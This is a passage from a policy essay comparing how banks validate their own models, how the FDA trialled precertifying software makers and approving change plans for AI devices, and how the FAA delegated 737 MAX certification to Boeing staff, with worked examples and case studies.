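The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, took the opposite approach. Its *SS1/23* (2023) covers fewer banks but imposes stricter requirements on them. In effect since May 2024, it sets out five principles, one of which is independent validation.

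| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All those under the two agencies, with effort scaled to size | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Those with permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models |
| Regular review | Every model, at least once a year | Varies with the model | The bank assesses itself against the principles at least once a year |
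| Who answers for it | Board and senior management | Roles that each bank defines | A designated senior manager |
| Generative AI | No mention | Excluded | No exclusion; the principles apply regardless of technology |

On 16 April 2026, the day before the US agencies loosened their guidance, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority extended SS1/23 to how these banks manage their stress-test models (*LIAF01/26*, 2026). But SS1/23's expectations are not conditions for permission to use an internal model, so a bank that falls short doesn't automatically lose that permission.

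The US guidance excludes generative AI in a footnote, which calls generative and agentic models "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score, remain covered. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative tools still fall under the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the problems themselves. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, replied that examiners already had usable tools.

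In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", a term taken from an executive order. Under the framework, controls should be stronger where a failure would do more harm, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and that a bank may vary even how independent its checks are, depending on how the AI is used. Supervisory expectations for an American bank's AI agents may well be vaguer today than those for its credit scoring were in 2011.

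### Validating a credit score

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict whether an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years. The bank and its numbers are invented, but the steps mostly follow the 2011 guidance.

**Inventory and rating.** The lending department enters the model in the bank's inventory, a register of models in use, in development or recently retired. The entry lists the model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. The bank rates the model as high risk because it will be used to decide on about $200 million of lending a year, so the model needs a full validation before use.

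**Concept and data.** The validator reads the developers' documentation, which should let a stranger understand how the model works, and questions their choices of method and variables. The validator finds that they trained the model on people who applied in branches, whereas many future applicants will use the bank's new app. The bank also doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and the validator can't easily fill that gap.

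**Replication and benchmarking.** The validator rebuilds the model from its documentation and runs the same applications through both versions. If the scores differ, either the code or the documentation is wrong. The validator also compares the model's scores with a credit bureau's. The bureau's score is also a prediction, so disagreement doesn't prove the model wrong, and agreement may mean little if both rest on similar data. Finally, the validator makes small changes to the inputs. If an extra $100 of annual income moves an applicant's predicted risk from 9% to 3%, the model is probably unstable.

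The bank approves the model and notes the doubt about app users. Two years later, the validator compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did.

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 104 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 212 |
| High | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 290 |

The model ranks the three groups correctly, and the differences in the first two could be due to chance. In the high-risk group, chance alone would usually produce between about 174 and 226 defaults if borrowers defaulted independently of one another, which they don't in a recession. The group had 290, so the validator looks for an explanation by splitting it by channel. The 1,200 branch customers produced 120 defaults, exactly as predicted, but the 800 app customers produced 170 instead of 80. At a loss of $6,000 each, the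 90 extra defaults cost the bank $540,000.

**Conditions on use.** Rejecting the whole model would be excessive, so the validator lets the bank keep using it for branch customers but requires an underwriter to decide every high-risk application from the app until the developers fix the problem. The bank then tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and should replace the old one only if the new one predicts better.

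**Monitoring and revalidation.** Two years is a long time to wait to learn of problems, so the bank also tracks early signs such as payments missed in the first three months. It also counts how often loan officers override the score. If they override it often and their decisions turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs rebuilding. The validator reviews the model again after any material change.

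The same method works faster elsewhere in the bank. Customers dispute fraudulent payments within weeks or months, and the bank can check a trading-risk model against a new outcome every day. If the model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 5% of days, losses should exceed that estimate on about 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. Thirty such days would be a strong sign that the model understates the risk.

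### Who can overrule the validator

In large banks, validators usually work in the risk department, outside the business that wants to use the model, though the 2011 guidance doesn't specify a department. The validators' boss needs enough standing to get faults fixed, and risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model. In the example, the head of lending can dispute the finding about app customers but should not be able to lift the restriction alone.

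Control staff can grant temporary exceptions, with deadlines and limits on use. Senior management and the board are responsible for the whole system, so a determined chief executive can probably still get a model into use. The inventory should then show an exception to policy, which the next reviewer can at least question.

That reviewer may come from internal audit. Auditors check that the inventory is complete, that validations happen on time, and that validators have the skill and the incentive to report bad news. They don't repeat the validator's tests, and they report their findings to the board. Here they might pull fifty high-risk applications from the app and check whether an underwriter decided them. The supervisor's examiners come from outside the bank. They can demand internal records, and their agencies can order changes and impose fines.

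### The London Whale

There is little public evidence on how often banks' checks on their own models work. US examiners' findings about individual banks are generally confidential, and a validator who stops a bad model doesn't make the news. Publicly known failures are weak evidence of the usual success rate, but they can show where the process fails.

In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held enormous positions in credit derivatives. Other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. In January the office's trades pushed the bank over a VaR limit. Late that month the bank adopted a new VaR model developed by the office itself, and the office's VaR fell overnight from $132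 million to $66 million.

A separate model review group had examined the new model. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the group had required only limited back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual results. The group also had not compared the new model's results with the old one's, because it assumed the more sophisticated new model would be more accurate. Staff in the investment office had pressed for quick approval. The reviewers noticed that people were calculating VaR on spreadsheets, which they considered error-prone, but the bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculation.

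One spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rate that rises from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet would give 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, when the correct result is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. The mistake halved every measured movement, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The task force could not determine how much of the fall in VaR was due to this mistake.

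The office disregarded other warnings too. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's investigation, reports that another risk model estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the office dismissed the estimate as "garbage", but the eventual loss was about $6.2 billion. By February, another set of risk measures had reached about 270% of the permitted amounts, and the head of the office agreed to raise the limit.

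Regulators had published SR 11-7, which specifically warned about spreadsheets, only nine months before the bank switched models. Under the earlier decision rule, the review failed on both d and a, because the reviewers missed the faulty formula and nobody made the bank fix the weakness they did find. A routine comparison of the two models would at least have forced someone to explain why the reported risk had halved while the traders were adding to their positions. Some of the office's risk managers later said they had not felt independent enough to challenge the office.

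The OCC called the model's implementation "shocking" and "absolutely unacceptable" only after the loss, and Senate investigators criticised the agency for failing to look into repeated breaches of the bank's risk limits. US and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in 2013, too late to prevent the loss, though the fine gave other banks a reason to take their validators more seriously. This is one case, and a trading office that assesses its own risk is an unusually hard test. Still, an outside reviewer would probably have done no better if the bank could ignore the reviewer's conditions.

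### Models the bank buys

Many banks buy credit scores, fraud filters or the data behind them. If the vendor treats its code, training data and method as trade secrets, the bank's validator can't rebuild the model or properly review its design.

Regulators say the bank must still validate its use of the vendor's product. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to demand evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the model, and a statement of where it might not work. If the vendor did not disclose the code, validators could rely more on benchmarks and on changing the inputs to see how the output changed. Banks should also track results on their own customers, keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and plan for what to do if the vendor disappears. The 2026 text is shorter but keeps the main idea, and SS1/23 also covers vendor models.

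This works fairly well for a credit score. If the invented bank had bought its model, it could still have found the 170 defaults among app customers, because it owns the loan records. But unless the vendor disclosed that the training data came from branches, the bank would have learned about the problem only after two years, at a cost of $540,000.

A large language model from a vendor is harder to validate. The vendor may update it at any time, making the bank's tests out of date. A default rate doesn't show whether the model summarized a customer's complaint badly, so the bank has to pay people to mark samples of the model's output, as Singapore's testers did.

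Vendor models also present the strongest case for an outside assessor. If fifty banks buy the same scoring model, fifty validators each examine it without seeing its code or training data. One assessor with access to both could review the design once for all the banks, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now say explicitly that outside parties may validate vendor products. Each bank would still have to test the model on its own borrowers.

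### What an AI company could copy

Separate reporting lines are the easiest part to copy. The forty-person company that sells the CV-screening tool could appoint one engineer who builds nothing, reports to the chief executive and can block a release. This would cost roughly one salary. But JPMorgan's review group was also separate from the model's builders, and it still approved the model.

A validator at a bank can warn colleagues that the supervisor will ask about a decision. The engineer at the CV company usually can't make that threat, and a company can't appoint its own examiner. The threat has weakened at US banks too, and the new guidance is only one reason. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner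 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Yet Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that same month that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Regulators may be scrutinizing risks to the financial system more closely and ordinary models less.

The bank's other advantage is that it loses its own money when it lends on a bad score. (In a collapse, deposit insurers and taxpayers may pay as well, which is one reason examiners exist.) The bank therefore has a strong interest in finding borrowers whom the model rates too generously, but a much weaker one in finding those it rates too harshly. If the bank rejects a reliable applicant because of a wrong score, it forgoes some interest and the applicant goes without the loan. Because the bank never lends the money, there is no repayment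 record to reveal the mistake.

Most of the harm from a CV-screening tool is of this second kind. The employer may eventually notice a bad hire, but it won't learn how well the people it never interviewed would have done the job. The company that sold the tool may not hear about the bad hires unless the employer reports them.

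## The US medical regulator's trial of approving software builders

Bank supervisors mostly judge how well a bank checks its models and leave the individual models to the bank. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, tested a similar approach with software makers. Under its Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, the agency would approve a company once for the quality of its work. The company could then sell new products after a shortened review or none.

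The pilot covered software that has a medical purpose but is not part of a machine, such as a program that looks for disease in scans. According to the FDA's working model for the scheme, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), hardware makers change their products every few months or years, and software developers every few weeks or months. The 1976 device law suits the slower pace of hardware. A software company waiting for permission may leave a known fault in place.

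The FDA chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants, Applied Clinical Trials reported. They were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA limited the number to nine because a US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more organisations the same questions.

### How the scheme would have worked

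A company had to show excellence in five areas: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture", which meant watching for problems and learning from users. FDA staff, or eventually accredited outsiders, would spend two to five days interviewing its engineers and clinicians and examining a sample of its products. They would also study its performance measures, which might include the number of critical bugs that customers report after each release.

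The company chose which part of its business the appraisers would look at and proposed its own measures. The FDA wanted a start-up and a multinational to be able to qualify in different ways, and it said the appraisal was not an audit.

Companies that passed but had a limited record would get Level 1 status, and those with a proven record would get Level 2. The review of each new product would then depend on the company's level, how serious the patient's condition was and what the software did.

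| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives a clinical decision | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Short review | Short review | Level 1: short review; Level 2: none |
| Serious | Short review | Level 1: short review; Level 2: none | None |
| Not serious | Level 1: short review; Level 2: none | None | None |

The hospital tool in the earlier example, which decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, drives decisions about critical conditions, so it would have needed a short review even if a Level 2 company had built it. Minor changes to any product would have needed no review.

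In the short review, the FDA would skip documents that mainly show that a company develops software methodically, because the appraisers would already have assessed this. Reviewers would still examine the product's clinical data, its specific hazards, its defences against attack and its instructions for use.

After launch, the company would share data on how the product performed. The FDA gave the example of software that marks suspected disease on scans and records whether the radiologist agrees. In the example, radiologists start rejecting more of the marks, so the company investigates, finds a defect and issues a corrected version, after FDA authorisation where the law requires it. But this check works only if the radiologist looks carefully and judges correctly. It also finds false alarms more readily than missed disease, because a radiologist who relies on the software may miss a tumour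 that the software missed.

### Good companies and bad products

An appraisal of a company describes its products on average, but a patient's risk depends on the particular product used. In an invented example, a company sells twenty products. Nineteen are heart monitors of a kind it has made for years, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault. The other is its first cancer detector, with a 30% chance. The average is under 2.5%, so the company looks excellent even though the cancer detector is dangerous. The FDA partly foresaw this problem. It listed a move into a new clinical field as a reason to reappraise a company, although it thought a brief appraisal or a document review might be enough.

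Lee and Kesselheim (2018), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Precertification Pilot Program for Digital Health Software*, worried that a developer that can sell without review has less reason to study whether its product works before patients rely on it. Monitoring after launch could reduce the risk, but the FDA has less power to enforce deadlines for data once a product is in wide use. They also warned that patients and doctors might assume somebody had studied the product rigorously. A commentator in Healio (2018) shared that concern and asked for clinical evidence that the apps were effective, as well as evidence that the programming was sound.

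Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA about the programme in October 2018. The agency replied the following June that the programme was critical for smart oversight of a fast-changing field. Still unsatisfied, the senators sent 18 detailed questions more than a year after their first letter, MedTech Dive reported. They asked about the appraisals, the pilot's legal basis and whether data from real use would be good enough.

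Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, argued that the approach would bring products to market more efficiently and draw more developers into health, according to RAPS's *Gottlieb Defends Digital Health Approach*. Neither benefit addresses Lee and Kesselheim's point about evidence. Two safeguards in the working model addressed it better: products from approved companies would have to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as any others, and a company could lose its status. Whether these safeguards were good enough depended on how well the appraisals and the monitoring worked.

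The risk categories also drew doubts. *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification* (Alon, Stern and Torous, 2020) applied them to 120 popular health apps for six conditions, including diabetes and depression. It classed 58 as exempt from review whatever the company's level. The exempt apps were more likely than the others to collect health information such as step counts (41% against 15%), and no standard feature separated the two groups. This is fairly weak evidence against the categories, because the FDA had based them on the condition and the software's role, not on such features. The study also recorded only whether a feature was present, so it could not show whether the exempt apps were dangerous. More oddly, the categories put a meditation app that claims to relieve anxiety in the same class as an app that only gives facts about schizophrenia.

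### What the FDA concluded in 2022

The FDA said in a 2019 update that it tested the scheme by reviewing products twice, by the proposed route and by the ordinary one. It began with old applications and then moved to new ones, and only the ordinary review counted. *Comprehensive Analysis of Clinical Studies and Regulations of Therapeutic Applications* calls Somryst, an app from Pear Therapeutics, the first product cleared under the programme, but by the FDA's account every application still went through ordinary review.

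The FDA's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), attributes much of the trouble to the law. The agency could formally use the pilot only for applications on its "De Novo" route, which is for new types of device, and the nine companies produced few of those. A De Novo decision also sets requirements for every later device that is substantially equivalent, so requirements written around an appraised company would also have applied to unappraised competitors. The FDA also could not make the companies provide information beyond what existing law required.

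The companies volunteered a good deal of information, but it was hard to compare. The FDA collected 250 measures and metrics from the companies, public comments and the literature, and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. It had started the appraisals without fixed criteria to learn what to look for, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Reviewers who had not attended an appraisal found medium-length summaries the least useful, because these left them with more questions than answers. They needed either a bare statement that the company had passed or a full report they could examine themselves.

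In the pilot, the FDA learned more from measures of how a company's processes performed over time than from the company's written procedures. The agency also concluded that it could reuse some facts about a company's development process across several products, so the company would not have to submit them each time.

The FDA could not yet identify even low-risk products for which appraising the company would be enough. For moderate-risk products as a whole, such an appraisal could not replace a review of the product's own clinical performance and cybersecurity. This is the most important finding in the report. Even if Congress had given the FDA power to demand more data from more companies, records of careful engineering would not show whether a particular program detects a particular disease.

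The FDA ended the pilot and said that the full scheme would need legislation. An expert who had warned the agency early on about its legal powers felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. The closing report's main findings don't include the number of products tested or how often the two routes led to the same decision. The nine companies were also volunteers chosen from a large field. So nobody knows whether approved companies would have released more bad products than ordinary review lets through.

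### Approving the change in advance

Software makers still needed a faster way to update their products, and AI made this more urgent because a developer can improve a model just by retraining it on new data. In December 2022, three months after the closing report, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes listed in the plan without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains.

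Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects, including the risks.

In an invented example, a company sells a model that reads chest X-rays and alerts doctors to a collapsed lung. It wants to retrain the model every six months on X-rays from its customers. In its plan, the company promises to keep the same purpose, adult patient group and type of image. It sets aside 2,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a collapsed lung, and will never use them for training. Three radiologists agree on the correct answer for each. On these X-rays, a retrained version must do at least as well overall as the authorised one. On those from portable bedside machines, which often produce poorer images, it may miss at most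 three more collapsed lungs than the authorised version.

| Test images | Authorised version | Retrained version | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with a collapsed lung | 368 found | 376 found | 368 | Pass |
| 1,600 without one | 1,440 correct | 1,456 correct | 1,440 | Pass |
| 100 of the 400, from bedside machines | 90 found | 84 found | 87 | Fail |

The plan bars the company from releasing the new version, even though it is better on average, because it is worse than the old one for patients too ill to leave their beds. With only 100 images of these patients, the drop from 90 to 84 could be chance, but the company accepted the limit before it knew the result. It can retrain the model and test it again, or keep selling the old version. To extend the model to children's X-rays, the company has to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers only adults.

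Retesting also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tries twenty has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test images.

The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, the main change from the draft was to cover all AI-enabled software instead of only machine learning. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Makers can use a plan on any of the three main routes to market, which are De Novo, the route for devices similar to one already on sale, and the full approval that the riskiest devices need. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and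 the kinds of change that still require a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that it is not legally binding. The potential market is large. In January 2025, the FDA announced that it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices.

### Trusting a procedure

Under Pre-Cert, FDA staff would have had to predict the quality of future products from their developers' habits. For the X-ray model, they have the easier task of deciding whether a version that passes these tests is good enough for this use. They also settle the pass mark before anyone has results to defend. Singapore's testing kit lacks that protection because each organisation sets its own threshold.

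The FDA still has to trust the builder somewhat, because the company runs the tests itself and could leak test images into the training data or quietly discard a bad result. The habits that Pre-Cert's appraisers looked for, such as careful version control and honest bug records, make both less likely. So appraising the company helps check whether it will follow the procedure, but can't replace the procedure. Aviation regulators have trusted builders more than the FDA has, by letting Boeing's own staff approve parts of its aircraft.

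A plan also catches only the problems its tests cover. If nobody had thought to include bedside machines in the tests, the retrained model would have passed. Plans suit a maker that controls its own model, since a company that builds a device on a vendor's large language model can't list the changes in advance.

The seller of the CV-screening tool could copy the idea without a regulator. Its customers could insist that an outside assessor approve a test to be run at every retraining, with limits for men and women, for older applicants and for people with career gaps. If the assessor charges £30,000 and the company retrains the model six times under the same plan, the outside check costs £5,000 per version. This would partly answer the complaint that annual audits are too slow for software that changes every few weeks. But customers would need to see the results of every test, including the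 failures.

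## Boeing staff who approved Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, under authority delegated by the agency. Unlike a bank's validators, who check their colleagues' models on the bank's behalf, a Boeing engineer with this authority can decide on the US government's behalf that part of a Boeing aircraft complies with the law.

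The fullest public account of how this went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation into two crashes. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its language is harsh, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails. Other investigators, including the Transportation Department's inspector general and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team the FAA commissioned, reached similar conclusions about the FAA.

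### How the FAA delegates

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any official, and the agency has never had enough staff to check everything itself. Waiting for officials would also slow every design down.

Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to the company instead. An experienced company such as Boeing could then choose and manage its own "authorized representatives" with little FAA involvement.

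The manufacturer first submits certification plans, which set out how it will show that each system meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to keep and which to delegate. It is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety and delegate familiar, low-risk work. For example, a Boeing representative could check the test results for a cabin reading light and sign for the FAA. The FAA then reviews some of the representatives' work, chosen by risk, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

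Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had between 42 and 45 staff, of whom about 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. That is roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. Boeing's managers and advisers also filtered what the representatives passed on to the FAA. This meant the agency received far fewer routine queries, but it also made representatives much less likely to warn the FAA informally.

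### MCAS and its hazard rating

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

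Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by its worst effect. On the usual scale, a "major" failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. No single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, so its engineers did not have to add a second sensor.

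That rating assumed that pilots would respond quickly, and federal guidelines allow four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing engineers repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018. No rule required the four representatives who knew about it to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

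Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a representative agreed. Boeing later replied that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS. But the same record shows that the name was for internal use. (Boeing did give the FAA some documents that described MCAS as new.)

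### The redesign of March 2016

At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that passenger flights rarely meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, although some others at the agency did. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

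| FAA group | Its job on the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots in the certification office | Check the aircraft's handling | In 2016, during testing; they did not tell the other groups |
| Boeing oversight office | Oversee Boeing's representatives | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training | After the first crash |

Boeing says it told the FAA and foreign regulators about the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff saw it operate in flight tests. The table partly supports this. But Boeing did not update the certification plans, where the engineers responsible for the whole system would have looked.

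Some Boeing engineers had noticed the danger. In December 2015 one of them, a representative, asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly undone a test pilot's corrections, the same engineer asked for a closer look. Another employee asked what a faulty sensor would do, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting decided that other systems would react to such a failure and that MCAS didn't need to be redesigned for it, and nobody passed these concerns to the FAA.

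Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The agency had planned to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS itself. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX that March.

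### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. The next day's crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

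Between the crashes, the FAA carried out its first detailed review of MCAS. The draft identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the rules. The inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

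### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, four months before the MAX was certified, Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of those who responded perceived undue pressure. Of that group, 80% had experienced it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at once.

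People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. But even if nobody else felt any pressure, the 39% of 520 respondents who did are about 200 people, or 14% of the roughly 1,500 representatives. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but that is not very reassuring if many of them were afraid to do it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision.

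The FAA should not have been surprised, because it had made Boeing agree, in a settlement that took effect in January 2016, that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA would not advocate for the company.

FAA officials felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the whole safety organisation responded, so the true share may be lower. The House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Moving a decision from a Boeing engineer to a government engineer therefore doesn't remove the pressure, although Boeing no longer sets the engineer's pay.

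### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Whatever its faults, the system was not regularly producing dangerous aircraft.

The record is weaker evidence for the ODA than it looks. It also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and many of the aircraft in service were approved under the older system of individual appointments. It leaves out both MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines. The FAA had also grounded the 787, which Boeing also developed under the ODA, after battery fires in 2013. And since other countries delegate too, there is no modern aviation system without delegation to compare it with.

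The argument about staffing is stronger. The FAA's Boeing office would have had to grow more than thirtyfold to replace 1,500 representatives, and the new officials would have known less about the aircraft. They would still have missed things. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment for the 787 had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA's reviewers had not noticed the omission.

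The FAA could have reviewed MCAS properly without replacing all the representatives. It needed a few experienced engineers to read two safety analyses with the new design in front of them. Hiring even 50 more engineers, at an assumed $250,000 a year each, would have cost $12.5 million a year, while Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. The agency would probably have found it harder to recruit 50 good engineers than to pay them.

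### Which safeguards failed

Boeing's insiders were competent enough. A representative identified the reliance on a single sensor almost three years before the first crash, which is better than most outside assessors could do. In the earlier decision rule, the chance of detection (d) was high, but the chance of a fix (a) was close to zero.

The clearest failure was that Boeing's account of MCAS, which the FAA relied on, left out the ten-second test and the engineers' doubts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. That judgment was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the analysis would have addressed this use of the stabiliser.

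The lack of a fresh review after March 2016 was almost as serious. The safety case should have been redone once the redesign let MCAS move a control surface four times as far, and Boeing did not repeat several of its MCAS tests after that change. Unlike a medical software maker that departs from its FDA change plan, Boeing did not have to submit a new application to its regulator. Instead, the FAA became less involved in approving the MCAS analyses after the design changed.

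Judging by the survey, protection from pressure also failed, but it is harder to establish what part this played in the crashes. In the emails about the sensor, the engineers seem to be persuading themselves that there was no problem, and none of the emails the House committee quotes contains a threat. A representative with perfect job security might still have accepted the colleagues' reassurance. A direct route to the FAA is therefore more important, because someone outside the group might have been harder to reassure.

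### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, addresses each of these failures. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives, who may speak to its staff directly, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, such as MCAS. The FAA must also examine the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical feature. This last rule still depends on somebody recognising that the feature is critical, and neither Boeing nor the FAA did so with MCAS.

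Two months later, the inspector general found that the FAA still did not oversee Boeing's representatives thoroughly and was short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, leaving less room for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

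The FAA has since returned one of the powers it took from Boeing, the power to certify that each finished aircraft is fit to fly, which is separate from approving the design. The agency took over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, as Funk (2026) recounts in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the task in alternating weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all MAX and 787 aircraft.

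The weekly comparison was a sensible test and gave better evidence than an inspection of Boeing's procedures would have. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been more careful than they will be in five years. The FAA also lost little by giving up its final checks. Its inspectors were certifying every new MAX when a panel blew off a nearly new one in January 2024. Workers had left out bolts, and the cabin wall then hid the mistake. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. None of this tests whether Boeing's representatives would report another design problem like MCAS, because these checks were of finished aircraft, not designs.

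## The outside check on company accounts

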